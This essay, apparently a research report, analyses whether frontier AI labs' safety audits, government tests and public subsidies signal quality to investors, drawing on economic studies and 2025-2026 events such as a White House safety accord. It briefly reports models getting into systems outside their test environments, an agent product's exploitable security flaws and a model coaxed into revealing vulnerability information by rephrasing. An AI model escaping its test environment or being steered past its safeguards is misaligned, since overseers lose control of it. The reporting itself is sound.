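In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately took this logic to its limit, using models in which sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it at no cost. Sellers can keep quiet but can't publish a false result.

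Suppose five labs have had safety audits, and investors who knew the results would value them at $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 billion. If none publishes its results, investors value each lab at the average of $30 billion, so the two best labs gain by publishing. Investors then value the other three at their average of $20 billion, so the $30 billion lab gains by publishing too. The $20 billion lab follows, because investors would otherwise value it at $15 billion. Investors then know that the remaining lab is worth $10 billion, even if it publishes nothing. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

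This result is a theorem, and it assumes that publishing an audit is free. Suppose instead that labs' values are spread evenly from zero to $100 billion, and that publishing an audit costs a lab $10 billion in delays and lost trade secrets. Labs worth less than $20 billion then don't publish, and investors value each of them at $10 billion. Silence still lowers a lab's valuation, but investors can no longer infer that a silent lab is the worst one.

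Unravelling also requires investors to know that a lab has a result to publish. When government tests are secret, a lab with a poor result can pass for one that was never tested. If half the labs have no result and investors can't tell which half, then with the same spread of values and no cost of publishing, every lab whose result would put its value below about $41 billion withholds it.

### When the worst firms want the certificate

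A certificate that anyone can get attracts firms that need to look better than they are. TRUSTe sold websites a seal that vouched for their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman checked sites with the seal against ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for spam and harmful downloads. Of the certified sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of all the sites tested.

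Edelman's explanation was that TRUSTe did little checking, so it let in dubious sites, which may gain many more customers from a seal than well-known shops do. Sites with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau were slightly more trustworthy than average. Even the TRUSTe seal was only a mild warning sign, because although sites with it were roughly twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, about 95% of them were sound.

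Agreeing to an audit can signal weakness if the auditor is lax and investors know it. Investors who don't know it mistakenly trust the worst firms more.

### When the best firms don't bother

Very strong firms may also skip an audit they would easily pass. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too Cool for School?*, called this *countersignalling*. It can happen when investors have other information about a firm's quality, even if it is unreliable.

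Suppose strong labs are worth $100 billion, middling ones $50 billion and weak ones $20 billion. An audit costs $2 billion and shows only that a lab isn't weak. Every strong lab will have a good public record and every weak lab a bad one. A middling lab has a one-in-four chance of a good record, and has to decide whether to agree to the audit before it knows which record it will have.

If only middling labs usually choose an audit, investors value a lab that passes at $50 billion. They assume an unaudited lab is strong if it has a good record and weak if it has a bad one. A middling lab that has the audit is left with $48 billion. If it skips the audit, it has a one-in-four chance of $100 billion and a three-in-four chance of $20 billion, which averages $40 billion. A strong lab keeps its full $100 billion by skipping the audit, and would look middling if it had one.

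Feltovich and colleagues also tested the idea in an experimental game, and players learned to behave this way. But the pattern is fragile. If middling labs had an even chance of a good record, they could expect $60 billion by skipping the audit, so they would stop agreeing to it.

A frontier lab could countersignal more easily about its technology than about its safety. Investors can try its models and read its revenue figures, but they know much less about its safety practices, and what they know is often unflattering. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got into systems outside their test environments during testing. A lab with that history can't expect investors to assume it is too safe to need an audit.

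### What British companies gained by choosing an audit

A 2004 change in British accounting law allows a rare test of whether agreeing to an audit is a good sign. The government raised the turnover below which a private company could go without an audit from £1 million to £5.6 million. Thousands of companies that had needed an audit could now choose whether to have one.

Lennox and Pittman, in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, focused on companies that were audited both before and after audits became voluntary. The audits offered no more assurance than before, so the only new information was that these companies wanted an audit. Their credit ratings rose, while the ratings of companies that dropped their audits fell.

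Of the measured evidence, this comes closest to answering the question about audits, and it suggests that agreeing to one signals strength. It also shows what a compulsory audit hides. *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, an ISCA article for accountants in Singapore, uses this as an argument against making audits compulsory.

The choice seems to have affected funding as well as ratings. Kausar, Shroff and White (2016) found in *Real Effects of the Audit Choice* that companies borrowed and invested more once lenders could see that they had chosen an audit. The effects were larger for companies that had trouble raising money and smaller for those with other ways to reassure lenders.

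But a company planning to borrow has a good reason to keep its audit, and might have borrowed more even without one. *The demand for audit in private firms*, which followed 6,274 newly exempt British companies for three years, found that riskier companies and those wanting to raise capital were more likely to keep an audit. Lenders may insist on audited accounts from a risky borrower, so a voluntary audit isn't always a sign that the company is sound. Lennox and Pittman's result suggests that keeping an audit was still good news on balance.

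If AI labs resemble these companies, a small lab that struggles to raise money has more to gain from a voluntary audit than Anthropic does. But a safety audit, unlike a financial one, doesn't check the figures lenders use to judge whether a borrower can repay.

### How much the auditor's reputation is worth

Investors also respond to evidence that an auditor does its job. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US regulator, inspects audit firms, including foreign ones whose clients sell shares in the United States. *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff, 2015) compares non-US companies before and after the PCAOB inspected their auditors.

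According to MIT Sloan, companies raised about 10% more outside capital and increased their capital spending by about 6% if the regulator had inspected their auditor. The companies hadn't volunteered for anything, so investors had no new choice to interpret, but they had more reason to believe the accounts. This differs from the British case, where the choice of an audit carried information even though the checking stayed the same.

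### What investors learned from compulsory tests

In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested whether the 19 largest US bank holding companies had enough capital to survive a severe recession. It found that ten of them needed about $75 billion more in total, and it published the results for each bank. The banks had to take part, so investors could learn nothing from participation itself.

Investors learned from the results of bank stress tests. *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (Dogra and Rhee, 2017) summarises two studies which found that shares in banks with larger capital shortfalls did worse than expected. Several writers, including Bernanke, credit the tests with restoring confidence in the banking system as a whole.

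However, the US Treasury had also promised capital to any of the tested banks that couldn't raise it privately, and investors may have found that more reassuring than the test results. Dogra and Rhee cite research by Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, who argue that publishing results can cause inefficient bank runs unless the government has money ready. A lab that fails a safety audit has no such promise of help, although it can sometimes fix a software fault much more cheaply than a bank can replace lost capital.

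An inaccurate test can do harm by reassuring people. Before the financial crisis, a US regulator ran stress tests on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and missed their insolvency. The regulator's worst case for house prices was milder than the actual fall, and it underestimated how many borrowers would default. Other research that Dogra and Rhee cite found that banks' stress tests became less informative once they were routine.

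In Dogra and Rhee's model, a regulator can recognise sound banks that follow a familiar strategy, but can't tell sound banks with an unusual strategy from bad ones. Suppose that of 100 banks, 60 are sound and familiar, 20 are sound and unusual, and 20 are bad. Without a test, investors see a 20% chance that any bank is bad. Once the regulator identifies the 60 familiar banks as sound, the chance rises to 50% for each of the other 40, and investors may stop lending to all of them.

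Banks that expect this will choose the familiar strategy, which exposes the whole system to the same mistake. Dogra and Rhee therefore conclude that a regulator should commit to publishing results when bad banks are rare or very common. If they are rare, investors will still lend to a bank that fails the test, and if they are very common, no bank can raise money without it. In between, publication does more harm than good. Labs facing a standard safety audit would have a similar incentive to adopt methods auditors recognise, even if an unusual method worked better.

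### What labs let governments test

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute have tested frontier models under voluntary agreements with labs. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work in September 2025. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attack that exploited them worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

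This could reassure an investor somewhat, because the lab had let capable outsiders look for faults and then fixed the ones they found. But OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these accounts themselves. Investors couldn't tell what else the testers had found, or how other labs would have done in the same tests.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a broader process. Newsday (2026) reports that the government can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their release, and that participation is voluntary for developers. The White House hadn't published the details by September 9, according to ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), in which policy advocates asked the president to release them.

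Secrecy hides most of what investors might learn from an audit. They can't draw conclusions from a lab's agreement if they don't know about it, and a lab that keeps a bad result quiet looks the same to them as a lab that was never tested. The secrecy may still be justified, since a detailed report on a model's hacking abilities could help criminals.

### Six companies, one signature each

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. By Mascellino's account, each company undertook to:

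- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it as well
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord was voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Signing therefore placed very little burden on an unsafe lab, and a choice that is no harder for unsafe labs than for safe ones can't show which labs are safe.

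Investors would have learned little from even a demanding accord once all the leading labs had joined, as with the nine large banks that accepted capital together in 2008. Some other model developers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, didn't sign, but investors couldn't infer much from that without knowing whether the White House had asked those companies to.

The labs' later fundraising is a rough test of whether signing signaled weakness. OpenAI reportedly fell well short of its target, while Anthropic sold more shares than it had first planned. Both had signed the same document, so signing can't explain the difference.

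### What could still tell the labs apart

In early December the companies agreed to deadlines. The internal team must be formed and the auditor hired by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work.

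A lab that misses the December deadline would stand out, because its failure would be harder to excuse when the other labs had complied. Investors could learn more from a lab's choice of auditor. The table assumes that half of all labs are safe, that every lab is audited, and that investors can see the results.

| Auditor | Safe labs that pass | Unsafe labs that pass | Chance that a lab that passes is safe | Chance that a lab that fails is unsafe |
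|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 30% | 76% | 93% |
| Lax | 95% | 90% | 51% | 67% |

Passing a lax audit moves investors' estimate by one percentage point. A safe lab risks almost nothing by choosing a strict auditor, but an unsafe lab is three times as likely to pass a lax audit as a strict one. If labs choose their own auditors and investors know which are strict, choosing a strict one is a much better signal than signing the accord was.

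Investors may not know how good an audit is. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so stricter rules about qualifications could bring it business. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), whose author has the same kind of interest, argues that a credible audit market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Their interest doesn't make them wrong, and the TRUSTe seal is an example of the problem they describe.

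Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues make the fullest case for audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They want auditors to have access to a lab's confidential records, model internals and staff, and to examine the whole company as well as individual models. They write that such audits would "enable more confident investment in and deployment of frontier AI". This is an argument about what good audits could do, offered as a reason to build an auditing industry. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems or promote auditing, so they too have an interest in that industry.

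Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and place the best existing assessments at the lowest. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level could they rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Labs can also influence what an assessor examines and whether the findings are published, and a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the model changes.

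The useful questions for an investor are therefore what the auditor could see, who chose and paid the auditor, and whether a bad result would have become public. Brundage and colleagues propose rules on each of these, and a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. Shroff's finding that companies with inspected auditors raised more money gives some reason to think such oversight would help.

An audit can make investors more confident without necessarily increasing total investment. Suppose half of labs are safe and worth $100 billion each, and the other half are unsafe and worth $50 billion each. Investors who can't tell them apart pay $75 billion for either. A perfect audit raises the price of each safe lab by $25 billion and lowers the price of each unsafe one by the same amount, so labs as a group gain nothing. They gain only if the audit also does something else, such as ending a market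 freeze or leading labs to become safer.

### Did share prices react to the accord?

The White House released the accord late on September 29, so September 30 was the first full day investors had to respond. The S&P 500 fell 0.3% that day, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq rose 0.2%. The Associated Press attributed the movements to economic data and didn't mention the accord in *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/30/2026* (ABC News, 2026). No known report links a change in any signatory's share price to the accord.

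That is weak evidence of no effect. Anthropic and OpenAI, the signatories for which a signal about safety would matter most, had no publicly traded shares at the time. Of those that did, Google's parent company was worth about $3.5 trillion in early November, so a $5 billion gain from signing would have raised its share price by about 0.14%, far too little to notice on an ordinary day. Other news would also have made any effect harder to detect. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that on the day of the signing the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings.

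The signatories' shares fell on November 5, two days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Rahman (2026) reports in *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost* that Nvidia fell 9.3%, SpaceX 9.05%, Meta 3.96% and Google's parent 2.2%. But the Nasdaq as a whole fell 5.5%, more than Meta or Google's parent.

Rahman links the sell-off to fears that the new Congress would scrutinise AI companies more closely and delay data centre construction. If so, investors dislike the prospect of tougher oversight, which is different from thinking less of a lab for accepting it. A law that applies to every lab can lower all their valuations without investors learning anything about a particular lab.

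### Will investors pay for safety?

An audit might convince investors that a lab is safe and still disappoint them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) offers one reason. In its mathematical model, a single lab supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, which bear the cost when the system misbehaves. A travel agency, for example, might suffer if its chatbot gave customers bad legal advice. The lab and the businesses can each pay for extra safety training, and they bargain over the fee for using the system.

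The lab may spend too little on safety because it doesn't collect the full benefit. In a simplified example, extra training costs the lab $60 million and saves its customers $100 million. The training is worth doing because it leaves the lab and its customers $40 million better off in total. But if the lab can only negotiate a fee increase equal to half of its customers' savings, it collects $50 million and loses $10 million overall.

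Confirmation from an auditor that a lab had done this training would be good news for customers but bad news for shareholders. Investors might then value the lab less because it is safe, even if they didn't suspect it was short of money or behind its rivals. But an audit could also help the lab charge more by proving how much it has spent on safety, which customers know in Tsoy's model but often don't know in reality.

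Tsoy also finds that a minimum safety standard raises spending on safety, but that a strict one cuts profits and might drive the lab out of the market. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, so it leaves out a major reason investors might value safety, which is that one serious incident could bring lawsuits or lead a government to shut down a product.

### When the government can block a release

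Agreeing to a test is a bigger decision when the government can stop a lab from releasing its model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. The company had already filed confidentially to go public, and Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, describes the worry for investors that the government might shut off its main product overnight.

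The evidence behind the ban reportedly came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells competing models. The researchers found that they could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and they took the finding to the White House. Anthropic called the problem minor and said rival models could produce the same information without the rephrasing. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling this ability a normal feature of models that write secure code.

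Refusing a government test wouldn't have protected Anthropic, because the information came from another company. A good test result might not have protected it either, since the two sides disagreed about how dangerous the finding was. Chris Wysopal, who signed the letter, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials were deciding. When a government has this much discretion, investors have to allow for its power over every lab, including those that have made no agreement with it.

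Testing can still add to the risk. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the ban, so a lab that opens its models to CAISI may be giving evidence to officials who can block those models. An honest lab with a safe model might refuse for that reason, and its refusal would reflect its view of the government more than its safety.

Audits can also delay releases, and labs with the most successful products lose the most by waiting. If a new model had accounted for a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, holding it back for 30 days would have postponed about $550 million in sales, and some customers might have gone to a competitor. So where tests delay releases, some of the labs that refuse may have the best models.

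The June ban doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to Anthropic's funding, since the company's valuation rose by more than half between May and November. But with revenue growing so fast, investors may have discounted the company for political risk and still paid more. David Linthicum, a technology analyst Roytburg interviewed, thought that anyone investing in these companies should have expected government intervention. If most investors did expect it, the May price already allowed for some of that risk.

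## Do public grants and subsidised computing power put investors off?

A sound bank with collateral could borrow at the discount window just by asking. Research grants are usually harder to get, because firms compete for them and officials or outside experts choose the winners. When a firm wins a grant, investors therefore learn that it wanted public money, which may count against it, and that reviewers who compared its plans with other firms' thought it deserved the money, which counts in its favour.

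In the earlier example, 27 of the 30 weak labs and 21 of the 70 strong ones took support, so 56% of recipients were weak. If those labs have to apply instead, and experts choose 14 of the strong applicants and only 3 of the weak ones, the share of recipients that are weak falls to 18%. That is below the 30% investors started with, so a lab that wins support looks stronger to them than it did before it applied, even though applying counts against it.

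For support to be a good sign, though, the experts have to choose well. Weak labs in this example are three times as likely to apply, so a strong applicant must be more than three times as likely to win as a weak one. If the experts chose 12 of each, half of the recipients would be weak, and support would still be a bad sign.

Bellucci, Pennacchio and Zazzaro (2023), in *Debt financing of SMEs*, list four conditions for a subsidy to signal quality, and think research grants generally meet them. Applying must take effort or money, the agency must have a reputation to protect, it must know more about the firms than investors do, and investors must be able to see who won. An emergency loan open to any firm that asks fails the third condition if nobody compares the borrowers.

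### What would count as certification?

Private money often follows a grant. Investors may take the award itself as evidence of quality (a certification effect), or they may care only about what the firm did with the money, such as building a working prototype.

Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of raising venture capital. An award with no money attached would raise that chance to 12%, and an award with money would raise it to 19%. Certification then accounts for two percentage points of the increase and the money for seven. If the award alone would instead lower the chance to 8%, it carries a stigma, even if the award and money together still raise the chance to 19%.

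Nobody can watch the same firm both win and lose, so researchers look for patterns that would tell the two explanations apart.

| Question | If the award certifies quality | If the money does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Does an award without money help? | Yes | No |
| Do larger grants help more? | Not much | Yes |
| When do investors arrive? | Soon after the award | Once the project has produced something |
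| Which firms gain most? | Those that outsiders find hardest to judge | Those shortest of cash |

The last question is the least useful in practice, because young technology firms tend to be both hard to judge and short of cash.

### Grants to small American companies

Most of the American evidence comes from the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, through which federal agencies pay for research at small firms. Lerner (1999), in *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, compared firms that had won SBIR awards with similar firms that hadn't. Over a decade the winners grew significantly faster and were more likely to attract venture capital.

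Lerner read this as certification, partly because firms with several awards did no better than firms with one. A second award brings more money but adds little to what investors know about the firm. The advantage was also larger in high-technology industries. Lerner and Kegler point out in *Evaluating the Small Business Innovation Research Program* that if officials had simply picked firms that were going to succeed anyway, one would expect a larger advantage in other industries, where success is easier to predict.

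That argument is clever but indirect. Lerner and Kegler concede that it is hard to tell whether awards help firms or simply go to better ones. They also describe companies that win one government grant after another without achieving much, which could also explain why extra awards didn't help.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used a better comparison. The US Department of Energy runs SBIR competitions on narrow topics, and its officials rank the applicants in each one, partly based on outside experts' reviews. A separate office then decides how many to fund. According to Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, competitions averaged 11 applicants and 1.7 awards, and officials didn't know how many firms would get awards when they ranked them. If the office funds two firms, the second- and third-ranked firms are probably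 much alike, but only the second gets the money.

A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the study, put the increase at nine percentage points, from 10% to 19%. That figure already includes the effect of any stigma from taking public money, so the grant's benefits outweighed any such stigma.

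The comparison can't show whether investors would hold an application against a firm, because both winners and losers had applied. Investors also had little opportunity to do so, since the department keeps the names of losing applicants secret.

Howell tested whether an award certified a firm's quality to investors by checking whether officials' rankings predicted how firms did later. If officials could recognise good firms, those they ranked higher should have done better, even among the losers, but they did not. The chance of raising venture capital jumped at the cutoff between winning and losing, and was otherwise about the same for high-ranked and low-ranked firms. A rational investor would therefore have learned nothing about quality from an award.

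Most of the about 30 investors Howell interviewed agreed, though a few saw a small positive signal. Matthew Nordan, then a vice president at the venture capital firm Venrock, said, "SBIRs have no signal value." Investors could have been mistaken about how well officials choose, and Howell doesn't rule out certification. But the evidence suggests that the grants helped because the money let firms show that their technology worked.

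Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from waves, won a first grant in May 2011 to test a prototype and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive credited the testing for the investment and did not think the award itself had certified anything.

### Why the second grant attracted weaker firms

Winners of the first SBIR grant could apply for a second one of about $1 million, and adverse selection reappeared at this stage. 37% of the winners never applied. Within two years of their first award, 19% of the firms that never applied had raised venture capital, compared with 9% of those that applied and lost and 8% of those that applied and won.

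On those figures, if 100 firms win a first grant, 37 don't ask for more, and about seven of those 37 raise venture capital. Of the 63 that do ask, only about five raise it.

This is probably mostly because companies with private investors were less likely to take public money, not because turning it down attracted investors. Companies told Howell that applying and reporting took so much work that it often wasn't worth it once they had private investors. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a later NBER summary of this research, adds that the rules also kept some successful firms out, because a company couldn't be more than half owned by investors or change its business strategy.

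An investor who knew this pattern might reasonably wonder why a firm was still applying. Howell found no consistent evidence that the second grant helped firms raise venture capital, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit. The same programme could therefore help firms that had nothing to show investors yet, and later attract mainly firms that investors had passed over.

### A certificate with no money attached

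A European programme, the SME Instrument, came close to running the experiment in the first row of the table. It offered small companies grants of €0.5 million to €2.5 million, and four independent experts scored each proposal. Many proposals passed the quality threshold but got no grant because the money had run out. These applicants received a certificate, the Seal of Excellence, to show to other investors.

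Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2022), in *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*, studied 14,904 applications and 719 grants from 2014 to 2017, comparing firms on either side of the award line as Howell had. Winning a grant increased a firm's chance of raising private equity by 7 to 11.7 percentage points, when the average chance was 4%. Firms that got only the seal did not raise detectably more private equity than those that had just missed it.

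Larger grants also had larger effects, and patents increased before investment did. Both patterns suggest that the grant money itself caused these increases.

The seal may have been an unusually weak sign of quality, however. In an average competition about 7% of applicants won a grant and another 36% got the seal, so an investor who saw the seal knew that the firm was above average but that the experts had preferred other applicants. A rarer award, or one with no prize above it, might impress investors more. Santoleri and colleagues thought it unlikely that investors simply hadn't heard of the seal.

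### Lenders may pay more attention

Studies of bank loans offer more support for a certification effect. Bellucci and colleagues examined a programme in the Marche region of Italy, where experts from a commercial bank checked whether each project made financial sense. Firms that won subsidies didn't borrow more in total than similar firms, but more of their debt came from banks, more of it was long-term, and its average cost was lower. Large subsidies had no more effect than small ones, which suggests that lenders were responding to the award rather than the money. But the bank that checked the projects may also have lent to the winners, having already learned about them.

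Meuleman and De Maeseneire's *Do R&D subsidies affect SMEs' access to external financing?* (2012) compared 1,107 successful Belgian grant requests with unsuccessful ones and concluded that a grant was a positive signal about a small firm. SKEMA Publika's *Subsidies by Bpifrance (ex Anvar and Oséo) Do Not Carry Enough Weight* reports that French innovation subsidies raised recipients' bank debt relative to their assets two years later, mainly by certifying the recipients. The increase was concentrated among young and very small companies.

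The studies may disagree partly because their methods differ. Firms that win grants may be better than similar-looking firms or rejected applicants in ways that a bank can see but researchers can't. Comparing firms on either side of an award cutoff largely avoids this problem. Santoleri and colleagues made that comparison and found no increase in borrowing.

But lenders and venture investors also want to know different things. A lender mainly needs to know that a firm will survive to repay, and an official check may help show that. A venture capitalist hopes for a few enormous successes and investigates companies closely before choosing any, and so has less use for a government's opinion. Lerner and Kegler report that venture capital firms have historically funded fewer than 1% of the business plans they receive.

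None of these programmes closely resembles a frontier lab's fundraising. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) found that SBIR-backed businesses pursue very different strategies from venture-backed ones, and most AI labs that raise money independently are venture-backed. Still, public grants made private investment more likely in the studies that measured it, with no sign of the stigma that banks feared.

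### The American government's stake in Intel

Governments can also support a company by becoming a shareholder. Guerini and Quas, in *Governmental venture capital in Europe*, found that investment by government-managed venture funds made European high-technology companies more likely to attract private venture capital. Managers of those funds choose among many young companies, much as grant agencies do. The US government acquired its stake in the chipmaker Intel in a different way.

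In August 2025 the government took about 10% of Intel in return for releasing $8.9 billion in grants that the company had already won. Court documents described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) show that Intel may have had little choice. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to mistake this for a negotiation. According to Intel's summary, the lawyer accepted that the board could refuse, but warned of consequences he couldn't predict. In its minutes, the board called the terms "not, in their current form, attractive to the company". Directors approved the deal two days later.

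An Intel shareholder is suing over the deal, and a judge was due to hear the case on December 10, 2026. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

Either way, the Intel deal was not a bailout in Che and colleagues' sense, because the government wasn't offering better terms than the market. President Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion on the day of the deal. By that valuation, Intel gave up shares worth $2.1 billion more than the money it received, which was already due to it. Intel was better off accepting than refusing only if the government's goodwill was worth more than $2.1 billion plus whatever part of the grants it would have received anyway.

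The lawyer had told Intel to consider the value of having the administration's support, including with customers. If investors agreed that this support was valuable, they could have valued the shares more highly without thinking any better of Intel's factories or designs. They also had little reason to think worse of the factories or designs if they thought Intel had been forced to accept.

Private investment followed in September 2025, when Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares, so the state's involvement evidently didn't put Nvidia off. But the two companies also agreed to develop chips together, and Nvidia had reason to want the administration's goodwill because it needed permission to sell advanced chips to China.

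Intel's share price has since moved far more than any plausible signal from the deal could explain. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026) gives the value of the government's 433.3 million shares at two later dates.

| Date | Value of the government's shares | Value per share |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, by Trump's estimate | About $11 billion | About $25 |
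| June 22, 2026, a record high | About $61 billion | About $141 |
| November 6, 2026 | About $24 billion | About $55 |

Much of the fall came on October 30, when Intel's shares dropped about 28% after a disappointing forecast. According to 24matins' *Intel : une séance catastrophique qui coûte très cher à l'État américain* (2026), the government lost about $12.3 billion that day, more than its whole stake was worth at the start.

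Demand for AI was also lifting other chipmakers' shares while Intel's rose. If those shares had tripled on average between August 2025 and June 2026, the same growth would have turned the government's $11 billion into $33 billion even if the deal had no effect on Intel's share price. Only the other $28 billion would then reflect factors specific to Intel, including new customers, better products and changes in management's plans, as well as anything investors had inferred from the stake.

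Looking at share prices only on the days when news of a deal came out removes most of the industry's rise from the estimate. It doesn't separate good news about a company's quality from hopes of future favours, since both raise the price.

Other American deals suggest that the favours can be large. In July 2025 shares in MP Materials, a rare-earth producer, rose by about half in a day after the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of its preferred stock. But the department had also guaranteed a minimum price for the company's output for ten years and promised it buyers for its magnets. That September, shares in Lithium Americas nearly doubled in a day after a report that the government wanted a stake. The company was renegotiating a federal loan at the time, so investors may have concluded that the government would now want it to succeed.

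Looking at similar companies that had no deal could help tell the explanations apart. If investors expect favours, they should also bid up firms that seem likely to be next, but they have no reason to if they have learned that one company is especially good. A change of government would be a second test, because it could end the favours without changing the quality of any company's mines or factories. Investors in an AI lab with a state shareholder, as some have proposed for OpenAI, would face the same uncertainty.

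### Computing power for AI developers

A small lab may have to train a model before it has anything to show investors. Subsidised compute could help pay for that demonstration, as the first grants in Howell's study did for energy companies. Investors can then try the model themselves instead of relying on officials' opinion of the application. A lab that already has a good model and plenty of investors gains much less, and might find the paperwork as tiresome as the successful companies in Howell's study did.

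Canada and Japan have both named the developers they support, so those companies' later fundraising can be traced. In December 2024 the Canadian government announced up to C$240 million for Cohere, a Toronto company that makes language models for businesses. The money was meant to help attract private investment to a new data centre in Canada, where Cohere would buy computing power. Cohere's next funding round, in August 2025, raised $500 million at a valuation of $6.8 billion, up from $5.5 billion a year earlier.

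The support was worth about US$170 million at most, or 3% of Cohere's earlier valuation, so the grant alone can't account for a rise of $1.3 billion. Cohere raised another $100 million in September 2025, but the investors included the government-owned Business Development Bank of Canada, so that money is weak evidence of what private investors thought.

Japan's economy ministry runs a programme called GENIAC, which helps pay for the computing power that selected developers use to train models. In February 2024 it named Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, among its first recipients. Sakana raised about $200 million later that year, and another ¥20 billion (about $135 million) in November 2025 at a valuation of about $2.6 billion.

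Investors had other reasons to back Sakana. One of its founders, Llion Jones, co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. The company had also raised about $30 million just before the ministry chose it.

The two cases show that a developer can accept subsidised compute and later raise private money on better terms than before, which stigma would have made difficult. They don't show that public support caused the later funding, since both companies might have raised as much or more without it. Successes like these are also more likely to be reported, because a recipient that failed to raise money would have had little reason to announce it.

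Governments could learn more about how support affects investment from records they already hold. If a ministry scored every applicant for compute and its budget ran out partway down the list, researchers could compare the next funding rounds of the last labs to get support and the first to miss out. The difference would show the total effect of support. Giving a public commendation to some of the labs that narrowly missed out would help separate the effect of certification from that of the compute itself. A contest that announces eliminations, as South Korea's does, would also let researchers see whether elimination makes it harder for a lab to raise money from investors.

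The rules of a programme may matter as much as its size. NBER describes a comparison of two kinds of SBIR competition at the US Air Force. Firms became more likely to raise venture capital after winning an open competition, where they could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need, but not after winning one with a tightly specified topic. A government that offers compute only for a model built to its own specification, such as one for official documents in a national language, may get the model it wants but leave the lab with little to interest investors.

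## How was OpenAI's talk of a government guarantee and a government stake received?

The AI case closest to a bailout began on November 5, 2025, at a *Wall Street Journal* conference. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company was looking to banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments to help pay for its chips and data centres. She said the government's part could be a "backstop" or guarantee, according to ITPro's *‘Governments should not pick winners or losers’*. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she replied "Exactly".

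With a guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't. Friar said this would make loans cheaper and let a company borrow a larger share of what it spends. Suppose lenders will fund 60% of a $10 billion data centre, leaving shareholders to find $4 billion. If a guarantee persuades lenders to fund 80%, shareholders need only $2 billion. *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (AFP, via SpaceDaily, 2025) adds that Friar was responding to uncertainty about how long AI data centres will last, which gives lenders good reason to be cautious.

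Friar withdrew the suggestion within hours, writing that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments". The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not "have or want" guarantees for its data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised "no federal bailout for AI" and said that if one leading US developer failed, others would replace it. Officials then told reporters that the administration was not considering a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

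### What OpenAI had asked for in writing

In a letter to the White House nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI (2025) had urged the government to invest in manufacturing, loosen energy regulation, help fund worker training and use more AI in its own agencies. The press reported the letter on November 7, after Friar and Altman had issued their denials, which may have made those denials harder to believe.

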